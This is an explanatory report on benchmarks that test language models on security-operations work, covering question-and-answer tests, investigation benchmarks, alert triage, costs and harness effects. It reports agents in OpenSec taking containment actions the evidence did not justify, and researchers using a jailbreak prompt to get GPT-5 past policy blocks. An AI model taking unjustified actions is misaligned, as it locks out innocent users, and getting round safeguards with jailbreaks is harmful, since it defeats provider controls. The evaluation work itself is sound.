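Researchers usually measure how often a model is right about ordinary security material by using a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. The experiments on refusals, hidden instructions and overreach don't measure this. In a question-and-answer benchmark, the model receives a report, a log or a record of what some malware did, and answers set questions about it. A program compares its answers with a key. Some benchmarks leave out the document and test only what the model remembers. These tests are easy to repeat, so a team comparing models is most likely to find scores from them.

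### CyberSOCEval

In September 2025, Meta and the security company CrowdStrike released *CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for SOC work. It has 609 questions on malware analysis and 588 on threat intelligence, which is information about attackers and their methods.

For the malware questions, the researchers ran public samples of Windows malware in a sandbox, an isolated machine that records what a program does. The samples included ransomware, password stealers and programs that disable antivirus software. The researchers used Meta's Llama 3.2 90B to write questions from the records, and security experts checked each question and edited it where necessary.

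The paper gives a shortened, made-up example in which a file called invoice_scanner.exe starts several other programs, contacts an outside address and drops a malicious file. One question asks which of four Windows functions best indicates process injection, a way of hiding code inside another running program. The answer is CreateRemoteThread, which a malware analyst would know without reading the record of the file's behavior. Another question asks how to start checking whether the outside address belongs to the attackers, with four methods to choose from. This is closer to an analyst's work, but an analyst would have to think of the methods herself.

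The real questions have up to ten options, and several can be correct. The model scores only if it selects all the correct options and no others. If the answer is A and D, a model that picks A, D and E gets no points, although a secondary measure gives it two-thirds of a point for the overlap.

Deason and colleagues tested models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek, including o3, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The models got 23% to 34% of the malware questions entirely right. Random guessing would get about 0.6%, or 4.3% if the guesser always picked exactly one option. The range was first published as 15% to 28%, according to Cyber Security News, but Deason and colleagues corrected the results after a team at Microsoft found a bug in the benchmark's code. Articles from before the correction still show the old figures.

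A score of about 30% means that complete and accurate lists of findings were uncommon, but a model can score that low while judging most individual options correctly. If a question has nine options and a model judges each one correctly 88% of the time, independently of the others, it will get the whole question right only 32% of the time. The score therefore doesn't mean that 70% of what such a model tells an analyst about malware is wrong.

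The threat-intelligence questions come from 45 reports by CrowdStrike and US government agencies. When given the reports as page images, the models answered 43% to 53% of the questions correctly, compared with about 1.7% for guessing. They scored five to ten percentage points higher when given the text instead. One question depended on a screenshot of malicious QR codes. All six models tested on it answered correctly from the images, but only three did when they also received the text, so adding more material can cause a model to miss the evidence it needs.

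Deason and colleagues were surprised that reasoning models such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem at length before answering, showed no advantage comparable to their large gains in mathematics and coding. The researchers suspect that the models lacked training on security analysis. Another possible reason is that many questions depend on facts that longer reasoning can't supply, such as what a Windows function does. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because it was between different models at their default settings. *CTI-REALM* (2026), a test of agents that write detection rules, compared the same models at different reasoning settings and found that GPT-5 and its next two versions did worse at high effort than at medium.

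For a SOC, the biggest omission is harmless software. The malware questions all concern real malware, so a model never has to recognise that a suspicious-looking program is harmless, which is most of the work on alerts like the accountant's. Deason and colleagues plan a later benchmark for triage and incident response. They expect the correct priority for an alert to be hard to define because it depends on the business.

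These scores are for models from 2025. The paper lists Claude 4 and GPT-5 as untested, and there seem to be no published CyberSOCEval results for models released in 2026.

### CTIBench and its 2026 scores

*CTIBench* (Alam, Bhusal and colleagues, 2024), an earlier benchmark that does have results for 2026 models, aims to test practical threat-intelligence work as well as general knowledge. Its 2,500 multiple-choice questions make up more than half of its items and draw on sources such as security standards, data-protection law and MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. In the other tasks, the model reads a short description and names the type of programming weakness behind a flaw, predicts the flaw's severity, lists the attack techniques, or names the group responsible.

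The 2026 scores come from an audit of eight security benchmarks, *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026). The table shows some of its CTIBench results from after the researchers standardised the prompts, settings and scoring. Of the models with 2026 scores in the table, only Foundation-Sec is specialised for security.

| Model | Multiple choice | Type of weakness | Average severity error (10-point scale) | Attack techniques | Group responsible |
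|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.1% | 75.4% | 0.81 | 6.7% | 82% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.5% | 74.2% | 1.02 | 5.0% | 70% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 74.4% | 70.9% | 0.93 | 8.3% | 50% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 73.0% | 71.8% | 1.34 | 3.3% | 20% |
| Foundation-Sec-8B | 56.4% | 69.4% | 1.39 | 1.7% | 20% |

The first two models already have successors, so the table is a record of early 2026. The gap between models also varies by task. Foundation-Sec is only six points behind Sonnet 4.6 at identifying weaknesses but 62 points behind at naming the attackers, though the test of naming attackers used just 50 questions.

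The scores for attack techniques look very low, but on the task of the same name in AthenaBench, which extends CTIBench, GPT-5.4 scored 66.4% and Sonnet 4.6 scored 79.2%. A buyer who saw results from only one benchmark could conclude that GPT-5.4 is useless at the task or fairly good at it, depending on the benchmark.

Berriche and colleagues found that Gemma-4 originally scored 100% at identifying weaknesses because the scoring program could read only two of its 1,000 answers, both correct, and ignored the rest. On another benchmark, GPT-5.4 scored 0.3% because the test set a limit on answer length below the minimum number of tokens (pieces of text) that the hosting service accepted. Every request failed, and the program counted a few letters in the error messages as correct answers. With a workable limit, the model scored 81.4%.

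Answer keys can also be wrong or debatable. Researchers ran an automated checker on 998 questions where most models disagreed with the key, and it judged the key wrong in 238 cases. Because these were the most suspicious questions, this isn't the error rate for the benchmarks as a whole. In other cases, whether an answer counts as correct depends on how strict the marking is. Llama-3.3 attributed one campaign to Transparent Tribe, while the key named a related group, SideCopy. CTIBench's scoring program marks this answer wrong under one of its rules and gives credit under the other.

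CTIBench also tests models differently from how a SOC would use them. *CTIConnect* (2025) notes that the original tests made models answer from memory. A team can give its model access to a vulnerability database, and then remembering a severity score matters much less than finding the right entry.

### SentinelLABS's criticism

*LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)*, by SentinelLABS, is the best-known criticism of these benchmarks for SOC use. It reviews four benchmarks, including CyberSOCEval and CTIBench, and concludes that none measures what matters to defenders. SentinelLABS has an interest in the subject because it is the research group of SentinelOne, which sells security products and competes with CrowdStrike.

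SentinelLABS mainly argues that the benchmarks test isolated questions, whereas security work is continuous. As in Splunk's Boss of the SOC exercise, someone else has chosen the questions. In these benchmarks, someone else has also gathered the evidence, and the model never has to decide when to escalate a case or stop. SentinelLABS wants tests that penalise a model for ignoring important signals and in which "I don't know, let me check" can be the best response. This criticism of both benchmarks is fair. In the accountant's case, a model could know every attack technique in the catalogue and still close the alert without asking whether she was travelling.

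The complaint about exam formats is less accurate. SentinelLABS calls CTIBench "yet another MCQ" (multiple-choice test), although its own description lists four other kinds of task. Those tasks still consist of single questions with fixed answers, so the mislabeling does little to weaken the argument.

CyberSOCEval uses language models to write questions and an algorithm to score the answers. Checking whether a list of letters matches the key doesn't require a language model. CTIBench also used a model, GPT-4, to write its multiple-choice questions, which is different from using one to grade answers. SentinelLABS is therefore wrong to say in its summary that all of today's benchmarks use language models to evaluate other models, and it contradicts this claim later in the same article when it explains how CyberSOCEval is scored.

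Having a model write the questions can still cause bias. Deason and colleagues accept that using Llama to write them might have raised the Llama models' scores, even though people reviewed the questions. Using a model to grade answers can also affect scores. Berriche and colleagues used a language model to extract and judge answers for their standardised scores, so the CTIBench results in the table partly depend on that model's judgements.

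SentinelOne has since built its own test from one of its malware investigations, in which new evidence repeatedly overturns earlier conclusions. According to SentinelOne's *AI vs AI* (2026), two of six model families completed all eight stages, and both made real errors. The test is closer to the work SentinelLABS describes, but SentinelOne also chose what counts as a good investigation.

### Confidence in threat-intelligence answers

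An analyst can't tell from an accuracy score which answers to doubt. Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025) examined this in *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, using 350 real threat reports averaging 3,009 words, whereas earlier studies with impressive results had mostly used single sentences or paragraphs. The researchers asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2 to extract the attacking group, the start date, the exploited flaws and the method of attack. With no examples in the prompt, the models found 87% to 90% of the exploited flaws, but about three in ten of the flaws they listed were wrong.

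The researchers call the models inconsistent, but the evidence for this is weak. They repeated each task ten times, and the resulting range for any score was at most 0.02 wide on a scale from 0 to 1, except when the models described attackers from memory, where it reached 0.06. However, two runs can get the same overall score while making different mistakes, which would matter to an analyst who asks twice about the same report.

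The evidence of overconfidence is stronger, though it covers only GPT-4o. Mezzi and colleagues compared the probability the model assigned to its answers with how often those answers were right. The four average gaps ranged from 13 percentage points for attack methods to 28 for exploited flaws. Adding worked examples to the prompt widened all four.

*From Unreliable to Usable* (Qian, 2026) repeated the extraction test on current models with the same collection of reports. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash typically stated confidence above 80%, but only 5% to 32% of their answers matched the key. The larger GPT-6.1 Sol was also badly overconfident. The overconfidence persists, but the figures can't show whether it has grown, because Qian measured confidence differently, by asking the models to state it, and scored answers more strictly. Every group or flaw a model listed counted as an answer,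 while the key contained only the main ones.

Qian had two other language models label a sample of the wrong answers, and estimated that only about 1% had no support in the report. An estimated 66% were background mentions, such as a flaw from an older attack that the report discussed in passing, and another 20% were relevant to the attack but missing from the answer key. An analyst who checks for invented answers by searching the report for each name would miss nearly all of these errors, because the names appear in the report.

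Qian also added a false sentence to 45 reports. When the sentence stated that the attackers had used a made-up flaw, the two smaller models included the flaw at least 95% of the time. This is hard to count as a failure, since a model asked what a report contains has no way to detect that one sentence is false. When the sentence described the made-up flaw as unrelated to the case, DeepSeek's model still linked it to the attack in 27% of reports and Z.ai's in 4.5%, which is a clearer mistake.

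Asking a model the same question several times is a better guide to whether its answer is right than asking how sure it is. For both smaller models, the 30% of answers that recurred most often across five attempts were at least 11 percentage points more accurate than average. However, when a model accepted a made-up flaw as real, it repeated that answer as consistently as it did for real flaws. Repetition can help an analyst decide which answers to check first, but the analyst still has to check them.

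Models' overconfidence varies by task. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which doesn't focus on security, Claude Opus 4.6's confidence and accuracy differed by an average of only about seven points. That result may not carry over to long threat reports.

### Leaked questions

Providers train models on text from the web, so a model may learn a benchmark's questions and answers if they were posted online before the provider collected that text. Its score would then partly measure memory. Open benchmarks are particularly exposed to this problem. Meta and CrowdStrike published CyberSOCEval so that anyone could use it, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *CTIBench* page shows how five models did on each of 5,483 items, which reveals the correct answer wherever a model's published answer is marked correct.

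A model's training data can also contain the answers without containing the benchmark. Public databases list the severity and type of weakness for known flaws, so the training data may include the official entry for the flaw in a CTIBench question. Alam and colleagues reduced this problem by using mostly 2024 data, which was newer than most models' training data at the time, but a model trained in 2026 could have all of it in its training data. Recalling published severity scores does not help a model rate newly discovered flaws, for which a SOC most needs an estimate.

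SentinelLABS complains that benchmark designers rarely deal with leakage systematically, although it credits CTIBench with comparing data from before and after the models' training cut-off. Another approach is to keep changing the questions. *Bridging the First-Hour Gap* (2026) describes how AthenaBench draws new ones from live sources. A team can also keep a private test set. It is unknown how much leakage has inflated the 2026 scores, but because leakage mostly raises scores, a buyer has more reason to doubt a high score than a low one.

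### Shortlisting a model

A high score is a reason to shortlist a model, because it shows that the model can read security material and handle its vocabulary. A model without both abilities would waste a team's time. Deason and colleagues offer their benchmark as a way to compare models' basic reasoning. They warn against treating a score as a prediction of performance in production, and they expect organisations to want internal tests.

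When Berriche and colleagues standardised the eight benchmarks, nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the ranking on at least one of them. Scores that different people obtained with different code are therefore a poor basis for ranking models. Small gaps mean little even when the code is the same. On SecBench, another of the eight, Sonnet 4.6 scored 89.7%, Qwen3.6 scored 89.1% and GPT-5.4 scored 87.7%, and these differences were within the margin of error.

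Adding more benchmarks of this kind may not help much either. Across ten models and 23 tasks, a single underlying factor accounted for 95% of the variation in scores, which suggests that the tests mainly separate strong models from weak ones. But the models ranged from small open-weight ones to GPT-5.4, so differences in overall strength were bound to account for most of the variation. The choice of task might matter more among models of similar strength.

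Tests based on analysts' actual work give another reason to use question-and-answer scores only for shortlisting models. *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026) has models sort threat articles by relevance, search for further evidence and draft a report. A survey, *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), cites it as evidence that scores on structured threat-intelligence tests do not predict performance on open-ended work. The material came from one organisation, so the result may not hold everywhere. Still, a SOC that connects the top scorer directly to its alert queue would be relying on the kind of score that did not predict open-ended performance in that test.

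## Investigation benchmarks

An investigation benchmark gives a model the evidence from an attack and tools for searching it. The evidence might be a database of log records, a recording of network traffic or a copy of a computer's memory. The model chooses a search, reads the results and chooses another, until it submits an answer or reaches a limit on turns or spending. Many of these tests use a simple harness called a ReAct loop, in which the model writes a short plan before each tool call.

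Some researchers count the malicious events a model finds, some grade its answers to fixed questions, and others grade its verdict on whether an alert is real. The same model can score very differently on these measures.

### A port scan, step by step

*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) describes a short investigation. The researchers, at Concordia University and Canada's defence research agency, gave an agent a recording of network traffic and asked whether the recording contained evidence of port scanning (trying many of a machine's numbered entry points to see which are open) and, if so, which address was responsible.

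The model opened a command line on an isolated machine and ran TShark, a program that reads recorded traffic. The output was too long to handle at once, so the harness split it into five parts. A model summarised the first part and updated the summary with each later one. The output showed 172.20.10.4 trying to connect to 172.20.10.5 on one port after another, which looks like a port scan, so the answer was 172.20.10.4.

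Weaker models simply named the address that had sent the most packets. This can give the right answer by luck, but a server running its nightly backup also sends many packets.

The wording of a question can also reveal part of the answer. In the original training exercise, the question was which address had conducted the port scan, which reveals that there was one. Jajodia and colleagues reworded it so that the model had to check whether a scan had occurred, but the new wording still reveals what to look for.

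### Finding every malicious event

In the Cyber Defense Benchmark, from the security company Simbian, a model gets no questions and has to find the malicious events in a set of records. Chona and colleagues built 26 attack campaigns from recordings of 105 real attack procedures. They changed the times and names in the records, which makes it harder for a model to rely on having seen the recordings in training. To pass, a model has to find at least half of the malicious events for every ATT&CK tactic (an attacker's aim, such as getting in or stealing passwords). Chona and colleagues consider this the minimum for using a model in a SOC without supervision.

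No model passed. Of the five models in the paper, only Claude Opus 4.6 reached the 50% mark on any tactic, and it did so on five of 13. Opus 4.6 was also the best of the 11 models in Simbian's press release, detecting an average of 46% of the attack evidence per tactic.

Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs* reports that Opus found 4.49% of all the malicious events and GPT-5 found 2.24%, so Opus found about twice as many. It gives their coverage scores as 0.46 and 0.17. Security Today (2026) reports a detection rate of around 2% for GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Comparing that rate with Opus's coverage score makes Opus seem more than 20 times ahead, but the two figures measure different things. The paper puts Opus's share of events found at 3.8%, presumably from a different set of runs.

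A model can average 46% across tactics but find only 4% of all records if some tactics leave far more records than others. Suppose an intruder's password theft leaves 10 records and their exploration of the network leaves 990. A model that finds all 10 password-theft records and none of the others averages 50% across the two tactics, but has found only 1% of the 1,000 records.

The 4% figure understates how well the models would do in practice. An analyst who finds one clear record of password theft can isolate the machine without first listing the other records. Missing a whole tactic is more serious, because the team might remove the malware but overlook the account the intruder created to get back in. The average per tactic is therefore closer to what a SOC needs, but 46% is still too low for a model working alone.

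The answer key also limits what can be concluded from the result, because Chona and colleagues derived it from Sigma rules, public rules for detecting known attacks. A SIEM running the same rules would presumably find nearly all of these events at very little cost. The test shows that the models are poor at finding events that existing rules already detect, but a SOC would mostly want a model to find attacks that its rules miss.

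The most worrying failure was stopping early. Each run allowed 50 searches, but some models treated the task as complete and ended the hunt with searches left. In a real incident, this would be the superficial search that the US government's incident-response guide warns against.

### Answering set questions

Models do much better when somebody supplies the questions. The main test by Jajodia and colleagues has 229 questions about 25 incidents, covering network traffic, computer memory, malware, phishing and logs. On average, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly answered 81.7% of the questions in each incident, GPT-5 answered 80.7%, and the small open-weight model Llama 3.1 8B answered 7%. However, Sonnet 4.5 answered every question correctly in only eight of the 25 incidents, and GPT-5 in only five.

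Mistakes tended to come in groups. For example, a model that failed to extract a malicious PDF from the network traffic couldn't answer the later questions about it. Mistyped or badly chosen commands were the other main cause of failure for the two best models.

Newer models also give up less often, and a larger share of their failures are wrong answers. GPT-4o gave up on 25.8% of the questions and answered 19.2% incorrectly, while GPT-5 gave up on less than 1% and answered 14.9% incorrectly. GPT-5 is clearly better overall, but more than three-quarters of its failures were wrong answers. An analyst knows to take over when a model gives up, but might put a wrong answer in the incident report without noticing the error.

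GPT-5 triggered policy-violation errors during testing, so the researchers obtained its score by using a well-known jailbreak prompt to make it complete every incident. A SOC that used GPT-5 without the jailbreak would have to deal with those errors and could get worse results.

Many of the incidents have solutions published online, so the researchers also tested the models on newer exercises, all involving network traffic. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 60% of the questions in seven of these, compared with 69% in the main test's network incidents, and GPT-4o answered 37%, compared with 51%. Jajodia and colleagues take the similar ranking of the models as a sign that leaked answers had minimal influence. The lower scores suggest that leaked answers may have had some influence, although the newer exercises may also have been harder.

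Leaked answers are a much bigger problem for Boss of the SOC, the Splunk exercise that Kassianik and colleagues used in July 2026. The agents investigated a defaced website and a ransomware attack at a fictional company by searching its Splunk logs. The researchers then asked the same questions with no logs or tools. The table shows the share of points each model earned. For the middle column, the model received the answers to earlier questions where the exercise provides them.

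| Model | With logs and tools | No tools, earlier answers given | Question only | Cost of the full test with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.9% | 74.8% | 50.0% | $28.80 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 92.1% | 39.3% | 18.4% | $33.66 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 77.2% | 50.5% | $44.29 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 19.9% | 14.6% | $32.04 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.7% | 18.9% | 13.1% | $29.66 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 62.1% | 54.9% | $56.42 |

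Opus 4.8 earned half the points without seeing any evidence. Some of the questions may be easy to guess, but the large differences between models suggest that some models had already learned the answers. Fable 5's 88.4% in the first column is therefore better evidence of investigative skill than Opus 4.8's 93.9%.

Among the open-weight models in the same study, Kimi K3 earned 87.1% of the points, DeepSeek v4 Pro 77.8%, and GLM-5.2, the model in Hugging Face's investigation, 68.2%. The researchers didn't report the no-tools check for these models, so some of their points may also come from memory.

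The newest results come from a benchmark that Cisco released in December 2026, covering attack, defence and the repair of vulnerable software. *Sec-ACE* (Yang and Karbasi, 2026) describes tests of 28 models on 1,294 challenges. The scores date from 10 November, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *資安代理人防禦成效難量化 開源基準Sec-ACE測評出爐* (2026). The defence part has 325 questions across 37 scenarios, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest on it, with 76.6%.

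### Verdicts on alerts

General-purpose models look strongest at triage. Jajodia and colleagues gave four models 100 alerts from network detection software, half of them real, with a recording of the traffic behind each one. The models had to decide whether each alert was a true or false positive.

| Model | Real attacks recognised | False alarms recognised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
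| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 47 of 50 | 42 of 50 |
| GPT-4o mini | 43 of 50 | 32 of 50 |

The first two models did very well. In the Texas lecture's example, a model with Sonnet 4.5's rates would keep all 9 real attacks and cut the 99 false alarms to about 8.

There are good reasons to expect worse results in a real SOC. Two misses out of 50 are compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, and that difference would matter a lot to a SOC. On a smaller set of alerts with only five real attacks, each of the four models missed one. The traffic came from laboratory datasets, in which the harmless traffic may look less like an attack than the harmless traffic that confuses real analysts. Each case also included a recording that the researchers expected to be enough to decide it, whereas deciding the accountant's alert may require knowing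 whether she is on holiday.

OpenSec is a public test of incident response in which agents can act on their verdicts by containing the incident themselves, and some of the evidence comes from the attacker. All six models identified the real threat whenever they acted, but their false positive rates ranged from 45% to 97.5%, so they also often took action that the evidence didn't justify. An agent like this would lock the intruder out of the accountant's email, but it might also lock out several of her colleagues.

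A model can also reach the right verdict without checking anything. Elastic, which sells security software, built a test to catch this. The test plants records of an invented intrusion in a working Elastic system and gives every model the same agent, tools and 21 requests, at three levels of difficulty. In one of the vaguer requests, the user calls the alerts "noise", and the model has to investigate anyway.

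Elastic records each tool call as well as the final answer, and hides the models' names from the judge. In one published example, the user asks about a suspicious file, and the model sends the file's fingerprint to VirusTotal and reports that 65 antivirus engines flagged it. Other models stated a verdict without looking anything up. An analyst who read only the answers would have trouble telling these cases apart, so Elastic gives an answer at most 6 out of 10 if the model skipped tool calls that the task required. This penalises lucky guesses, which is sensible because a model that guesses would get other cases wrong.

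The fingerprint of the suspicious file in this test belongs to EICAR, a harmless file that antivirus programs deliberately flag so that people can check that the programs work. Elastic chose it because VirusTotal's result for it never changes. But EICAR is a poor choice in one respect, because its fingerprint is well known. A model that recognised it could correctly say that the file was harmless, but Elastic counts "clean" as a wrong answer.

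Elastic describes these invented verdicts but doesn't say how often they occur. It reports that the ranking of models changes with the task, and that a model that reasons well about threats may be mediocre at carrying out a response in the right order. Elastic's results page sorts models by an overall score that averages three sets of tests, one of which measures how well a model converts another company's detection rules into Elastic's format. A SOC that wants help with triage should look at the alert analysis scores instead. It should also check how often each model crashed or timed out, because Elastic leaves failed attempts out of the quality average.

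### Attack and defence scores compared

*GPT-6 пошла в атаку, Claude заняла оборону* (roughly, "GPT-6 went on the attack, Claude took up the defence"; Antipov, 2026) is a Russian report on Cisco's benchmark. The scores behind the headline are accurate. GPT-6 Cyber came first in both kinds of attack test, with 78.9% on capture-the-flag challenges and 86.9% on breaking into vulnerable systems. Claude models led the other two categories, with Opus 5.5 first in defence and Fable 5.1 first in repairing software, at 74.7%.

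The headline could still mislead a buyer, because GPT-6 Cyber is a specialised model and its scores don't describe the general-purpose GPT-6 models. Yang and Karbasi also report that ten of the 28 models have no attack results, in eight cases because their providers refused the attack tasks or don't serve them. Those ten have seven of the eight best defence scores. The models that lead in defence may also be excellent at attack, but the benchmark can't measure this if their providers block the attempt.

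Kassianik and colleagues found an even sharper contrast. Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts at the attack challenges and scored zero, but it refused during only five of 93 attempts at the defensive questions. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 of the 117 attack attempts and none of the defensive ones. Both models were among the better investigators, but a team that selected models by their attack scores would have rejected them.

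After OpenAI verified the researchers' account for trusted access, Sol's attack score rose from 9.4% to 87.2%, as expected. Its defence score fell from 91.4% to 78.8% on the same test, and the other two GPT-5.6 models' defence scores fell by similar amounts. Kassianik and colleagues don't attribute these drops to the verification, because OpenAI could have changed other things between the runs. Whatever the cause, a team's earlier results may no longer apply after it receives approval, even if the model's name hasn't changed.

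### What extra spending buys

These investigations can be cheap to run. In the test by Kassianik and colleagues, Opus 4.8 cost about 31 cents per attempt at a question. That covers the model and paid lookups, but not the computers that run Splunk or an analyst's time reviewing the answer, which would probably cost more.

Open-ended hunting costs more. According to Black Hat MEA, a run on Simbian's test cost an average of $17.98 with Opus 4.6 and $0.19 with Gemini 3 Flash, which found about a third as many events. A company that ran one hunt a day with Opus would spend about $6,600 a year, an amount many SOCs could afford. Running one for each of 500 daily alerts would cost almost $9,000 a day.

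Paying for a better model and letting the same model work longer are different decisions. When Kassianik and colleagues doubled the spending limit for DeepSeek v4 Flash, its defence score rose only from 73.0% to 73.9%. In the attack challenges, raising its limit from $0.80 to $2.10 raised its score from 76% to 86%. An attacker can keep trying until something works, but in an investigation the agent often spent the extra money on more searches after missing the important field in the logs. Opus 4.8 earned the highest score with 603 tool calls, while DeepSeek v4 Flash made 4,450.

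Price is also a poor guide to quality across models. Antipov reports that the average cost per task on Cisco's capture-the-flag challenges ranged from 6 cents to $3.84, and the cheapest model, GPT-6 Luna, beat the three most expensive. Those are attack tasks, so the finding may not hold for investigations.

### How much the harness changes a score

Simbian argues that a harness is useful because it supplies context about the company and keeps the investigation going. Other researchers have measured how much a harness contributes.

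Jajodia and colleagues tested their harness with parts of it switched off. Normally, the agent handled an incident's questions one at a time. When it received them all together, GPT-5's score on network incidents fell from 88% to 75%, and GPT-4o's fell from 51% to 30%. Without the step that summarised long tool output, GPT-4o exceeded its context window in 11 of the 25 incidents and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in seven. GPT-5 has a much larger context window and never exceeded it. It did slightly better at malware analysis without the summaries, probably because they sometimes left out a useful detail.

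A harness built for one generation of models can therefore limit the performance of the next. But a simple change, giving GPT-5 its questions in order, still raised its score by 13 points.

Other benchmarks also show large effects. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) reports that in contests where agents both attack and defend, results differed by up to 2.6-fold depending on how well the harness suited the model. In Microsoft's ExCyTIn-Bench, which is closer to SOC work, agents search 57 tables of logs from eight simulated attacks on a fictional company, according to SC Media's *Microsoft announces open-source benchmark for AI agent cybersecurity investigations*. Microsoft (2025) found that a combination of techniques, including having the model review its own work and picking the best of several attempts, scored 56.3%. Newer models came close but didn't surpass it. In CTI-REALM,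 the test of writing detection rules, Microsoft closed about a third of the gap between a smaller model and a much larger one by giving the smaller model workflow tips written by people.

This evidence supports Simbian's general argument, but not the size of the improvement it advertises. SecurityBrief US quotes the company as claiming "95% accuracy in production enterprise environments" with techniques of this kind. Without a definition of accuracy, that figure could mean very little, as with the model that dismissed every alarm in the Texas example. Accuracy is also a different measure from the share of malicious events found, so the figure doesn't show that a harness raises a model from 4% to 95%.

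Simbian's two public tests also lead to the same sales pitch. In June 2025, Simbian ran models inside its own product and announced that they were "more capable than commonly believed" at investigating alerts. In April 2026, it ran them in a simple loop, and all failed. Both results can be true because the tasks and harnesses differed, but a customer would reasonably want the April test repeated with Simbian's harness.

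The other sponsors have interests too. Elastic tests how well models run its own agent, which is more useful to its customers than to anyone else. Cisco's announcement quotes Stanford professor Ashish Goel on the importance of keeping benchmarks independent of model developers, but Cisco develops the Foundation-Sec models. It has published Sec-ACE's code, so other people can at least check the scores. Canada's defence department and a research council funded Jajodia and colleagues, who have no obvious product to sell.

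### Progress since the spring

Chona and colleagues concluded in April that the models then available were poorly suited to open-ended threat hunting. Models have changed substantially since. Simbian's published results include Opus 4.7, according to MSSP Alert's *New Simbian benchmark shows cyber defense limits of AI models*, but not Opus 5.5 or any GPT-6 model. Nobody can say exactly how far current models have surpassed the spring results without rerunning the same test.

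The closest comparison is the part of Sec-ACE in which agents hunt for threats in Windows logs. Antipov reports that the best score there was 64.3%. This is far above the 3.8% of events that Opus 4.6 found, but some of the difference must come from the task. Cisco asks agents set questions, and answering those is easier than finding every malicious event without hints.

Jajodia and colleagues tested each generation on the same incidents, so their results give a better idea of the pace of improvement. The average score rose from 58% with GPT-4o to 81% with GPT-5, and from 71% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 82% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models of late 2026 have very likely improved further and would probably beat Opus 4.6 on Simbian's test by a wide margin, but it is much less certain that they would pass. The best model on Cisco's Windows tasks still got more than a third of the questions wrong,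 even though someone else chose the questions.

### What simulated networks leave out

Nearly all of these tests contain an attack. An agent that always assumes there is one would be right on that point in Simbian's campaigns, Elastic's scenario and the Splunk exercise, but usually wrong in a real SOC. The triage test by Jajodia and colleagues is a useful exception because it includes false alarms, but these involve only one alert and one recording.

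Jajodia and colleagues also assume that all the files an agent needs are intact and accessible. In a real intrusion, the attacker may have deleted logs, or the company may never have turned on logging for the relevant machine. A database of 135,000 records is too large for a model to read in full, but a big company can produce that many records in minutes.

A simulated company also has no routine of its own and no staff to ask. The SOC manager's model kept flagging the nightly backups, and a test without backups wouldn't have shown that problem.

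These benchmarks also don't compare models with human analysts. Jajodia and colleagues wanted to test models against the level expected of a junior analyst, and took their incidents from websites that train junior analysts. But the 14 security professionals and researchers in their study only rated the wording of the questions and didn't investigate the incidents. Without a human score to compare with Sonnet 4.5's 81.7%, it's hard for a SOC to judge how good that result is.

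A trial in which analysts handled the same cases with and without a model would provide that comparison. It would also show how much the analyst's review improves the results, which can't be determined from the model's score alone. For example, an analyst who knows the network might see immediately that the model has mistaken the backup server for a port scanner.

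## How a security team can test a model for its own work

A security team can run that kind of comparison on its own alerts. It has past cases, analysts who know the network, and facts no benchmark designer has, such as which addresses belong to the company's VPN. Suppose a SOC wants a general-purpose model to help with sign-in alerts like the accountant's, and the provider has published nothing about such work.

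### Fixing the task and the authority

According to Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities*, the NCSC advises organisations to ask first what they want to achieve and whether AI is the best way to do it. The same questions apply to a security team testing a model for its own work. For example, a rule that recognises the company's VPN addresses might remove many false sign-in alerts at almost no cost, so the model would only have to help with the rest. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by agencies from five countries, also suggests that organisations could reduce or drop low-value processes instead of giving them to an agent.

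The team then has to define a task narrow enough to test, such as "Rank alerts about sign-ins from distant places, using the user's last 30 days of sign-ins, before an analyst opens them." This specifies the input, the output and the person who acts on the output, so a tester can decide which answers to count. A task like "Help with triage" is too vague for that.

A team needs to define the model's authority just as precisely. The Cloud Security Alliance has proposed provisional levels, D0 to D5, which the table applies to sign-in alerts. The table's descriptions are an interpretation, not the Alliance's wording, so a team should write its own before using the labels.

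| Level | What the system may do with a sign-in alert |
|---|---|
| D0 | Explain or summarise text that an analyst pastes in |
| D1 | Search the logs through a read-only account |
| D2 | Recommend a priority or verdict, while an analyst decides every case |
| D3 | Prepare an action, such as a password reset, that a person approves each time |
| D4 | Take narrow, reversible actions alone, including closing alerts |
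| D5 | Make lasting changes to production systems alone |

Closing an alert belongs at D4 because nobody may ever look at that alert again. The level also depends on what the system's credentials allow. An agent instructed only to read still has at least D4 authority if its account can disable users, whatever level is written in the project plan. The SOC in this example wants D2.

### Checking the licence, source and version

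A licence can rule out a model before anyone runs it, and terms can differ within one model family. Alibaba released most sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder under a permissive licence but the 3-billion-parameter version under a research licence. The provider's usage policy matters in the same way for a hosted model, especially for a firm that runs a SOC for customers.

For an open-weight model, the team should record who published the files, the exact revision and a cryptographic hash of each file, because anyone can upload an altered copy under a similar name. Some file formats can run code when a program loads them, so the team should first load the model on an isolated machine. In the July intrusion at Hugging Face, attackers got in through a related weakness, using a malicious dataset to exploit a loader that runs remote code. If the team plans to use a compressed build, it must test that build,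 since compression can change the model's answers.

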